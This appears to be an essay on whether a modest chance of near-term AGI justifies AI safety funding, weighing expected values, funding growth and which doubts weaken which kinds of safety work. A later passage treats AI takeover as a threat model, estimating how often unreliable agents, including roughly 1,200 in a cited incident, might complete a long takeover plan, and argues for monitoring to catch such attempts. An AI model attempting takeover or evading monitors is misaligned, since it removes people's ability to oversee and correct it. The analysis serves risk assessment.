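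Even people who doubt that AGI is near usually give it some chance, and effective altruists have argued online about how much spending that chance can justify. A critic accused the movement of expecting AGI much too soon, citing the AAAI survey in which 76% of respondents thought current approaches were unlikely to produce it. One reader answered that someone who calls an event "unlikely" may still give it a 10% chance, and that a 10% chance of transformative AI this decade was enough to justify the movement's efforts. Another pointed out that the survey did not show that most experts would put the chance that high.

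The more interesting objection was that even a 10% chance might not be enough to justify spending on AI safety. The money could have gone to nuclear disarmament or other efforts to prevent catastrophe, so the case also depends on how likely and how harmful other disasters are, and on what happens after this decade. The reader who had proposed the 10% figure replied that a comparison of expected values already accounts for those alternatives. Both were right about the method, though neither calculated the expected values.

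Suppose safety work does good only if transformative AI arrives this decade, and the chance of that is 10%. To be the better use of money, a dollar spent on safety must then do more than ten times as much good in that case as a dollar spent on the best alternative. If AI otherwise arrives later and today's work keeps a fifth of its value, the required ratio falls to about 3.6. Only someone who expects advanced AI to arrive eventually can count on that later value, so two people who agree on the 10% can reasonably disagree about the spending.

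The defence also relied on the field being small. The reader described it as a few hundred people and a few hundred million dollars a year, but Manifund expected funders to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. If funders backed the best projects first, each extra dollar probably does less good than it used to, so a 10% chance that justified the old budget may not justify the new one.

Other commenters doubted that every safety project reduces danger. Racing China to build AGI first, or sabotaging other countries' projects, could make war more likely. A pause could slow medical research for no benefit if the systems it stopped would never have been dangerous. A 10% chance is therefore a reason to look for good projects, but each project still needs its own justification.

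### Which doubts count against which work

The table shows how each doubt, if correct, would change the need for four kinds of safety work. It does not cover whether donors could still pay for that work.

| Doubt | Testing and policing present products | Making society more resilient | Urgent research on controlling future AI | Training people for later work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI shares are overpriced | No change | No change | No change | No change |
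| Current systems are unreliable | Greater need | Greater need | Somewhat less | Little change |
| Organisations will adopt AI slowly | Somewhat less | Little change, but more time | Little change | Little change |
| AGI is decades away | No change | Little change | Much less | Little change |
| AI cannot have goals of its own | No change | No change | Somewhat less | Somewhat less |

Overpriced AI shares do not imply that AI is safe. Matthew Scherer, who thinks AI is in a speculative bubble, told The Capitol Forum that the railway bubble of the 1870s led to a long depression even though railways were a revolutionary technology. In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, he argues that the bubble is the more pressing danger. But that ranking needs an argument about the apocalypse as well as one about share prices. If someone thinks shares are overpriced because AI progress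 is about to stall, the expected stall is what matters for safety.

The unreliability of current systems is a good reason to keep them away from weapons and hospitals until they pass demanding tests, but it also makes a takeover by these systems less likely, because a long plan offers many chances to fail. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete a 20-step plan about 36% of the time and a 100-step plan only 0.6%.

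That protection is weaker when there are many agents. Phillips puts the number of agents in the Hugging Face incident at roughly 1,200. If each independently attempted the 100-step plan, about seven would be expected to succeed. Real agents can also notice and correct their mistakes, which improves their chances. But more than a thousand failed attempts would be hard to hide, and agents built on the same model tend to fail in the same places. Unreliability is therefore a reason to invest in monitoring, which can catch failed attempts before one succeeds, but only a modest reason to think work on control is unnecessary.

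The claim that AGI is decades away does weaken the case for urgent work on preventing loss of control. Toby Ord's advice to build the field first and leave most specific research for later would apply to a funder who is confident that AGI is 30 years away. But few people can be that confident. Someone whose best guess is 30 years may still see a 10% chance of AGI within ten, and would then have to decide, as the forum's readers did, how much weight to give that chance.
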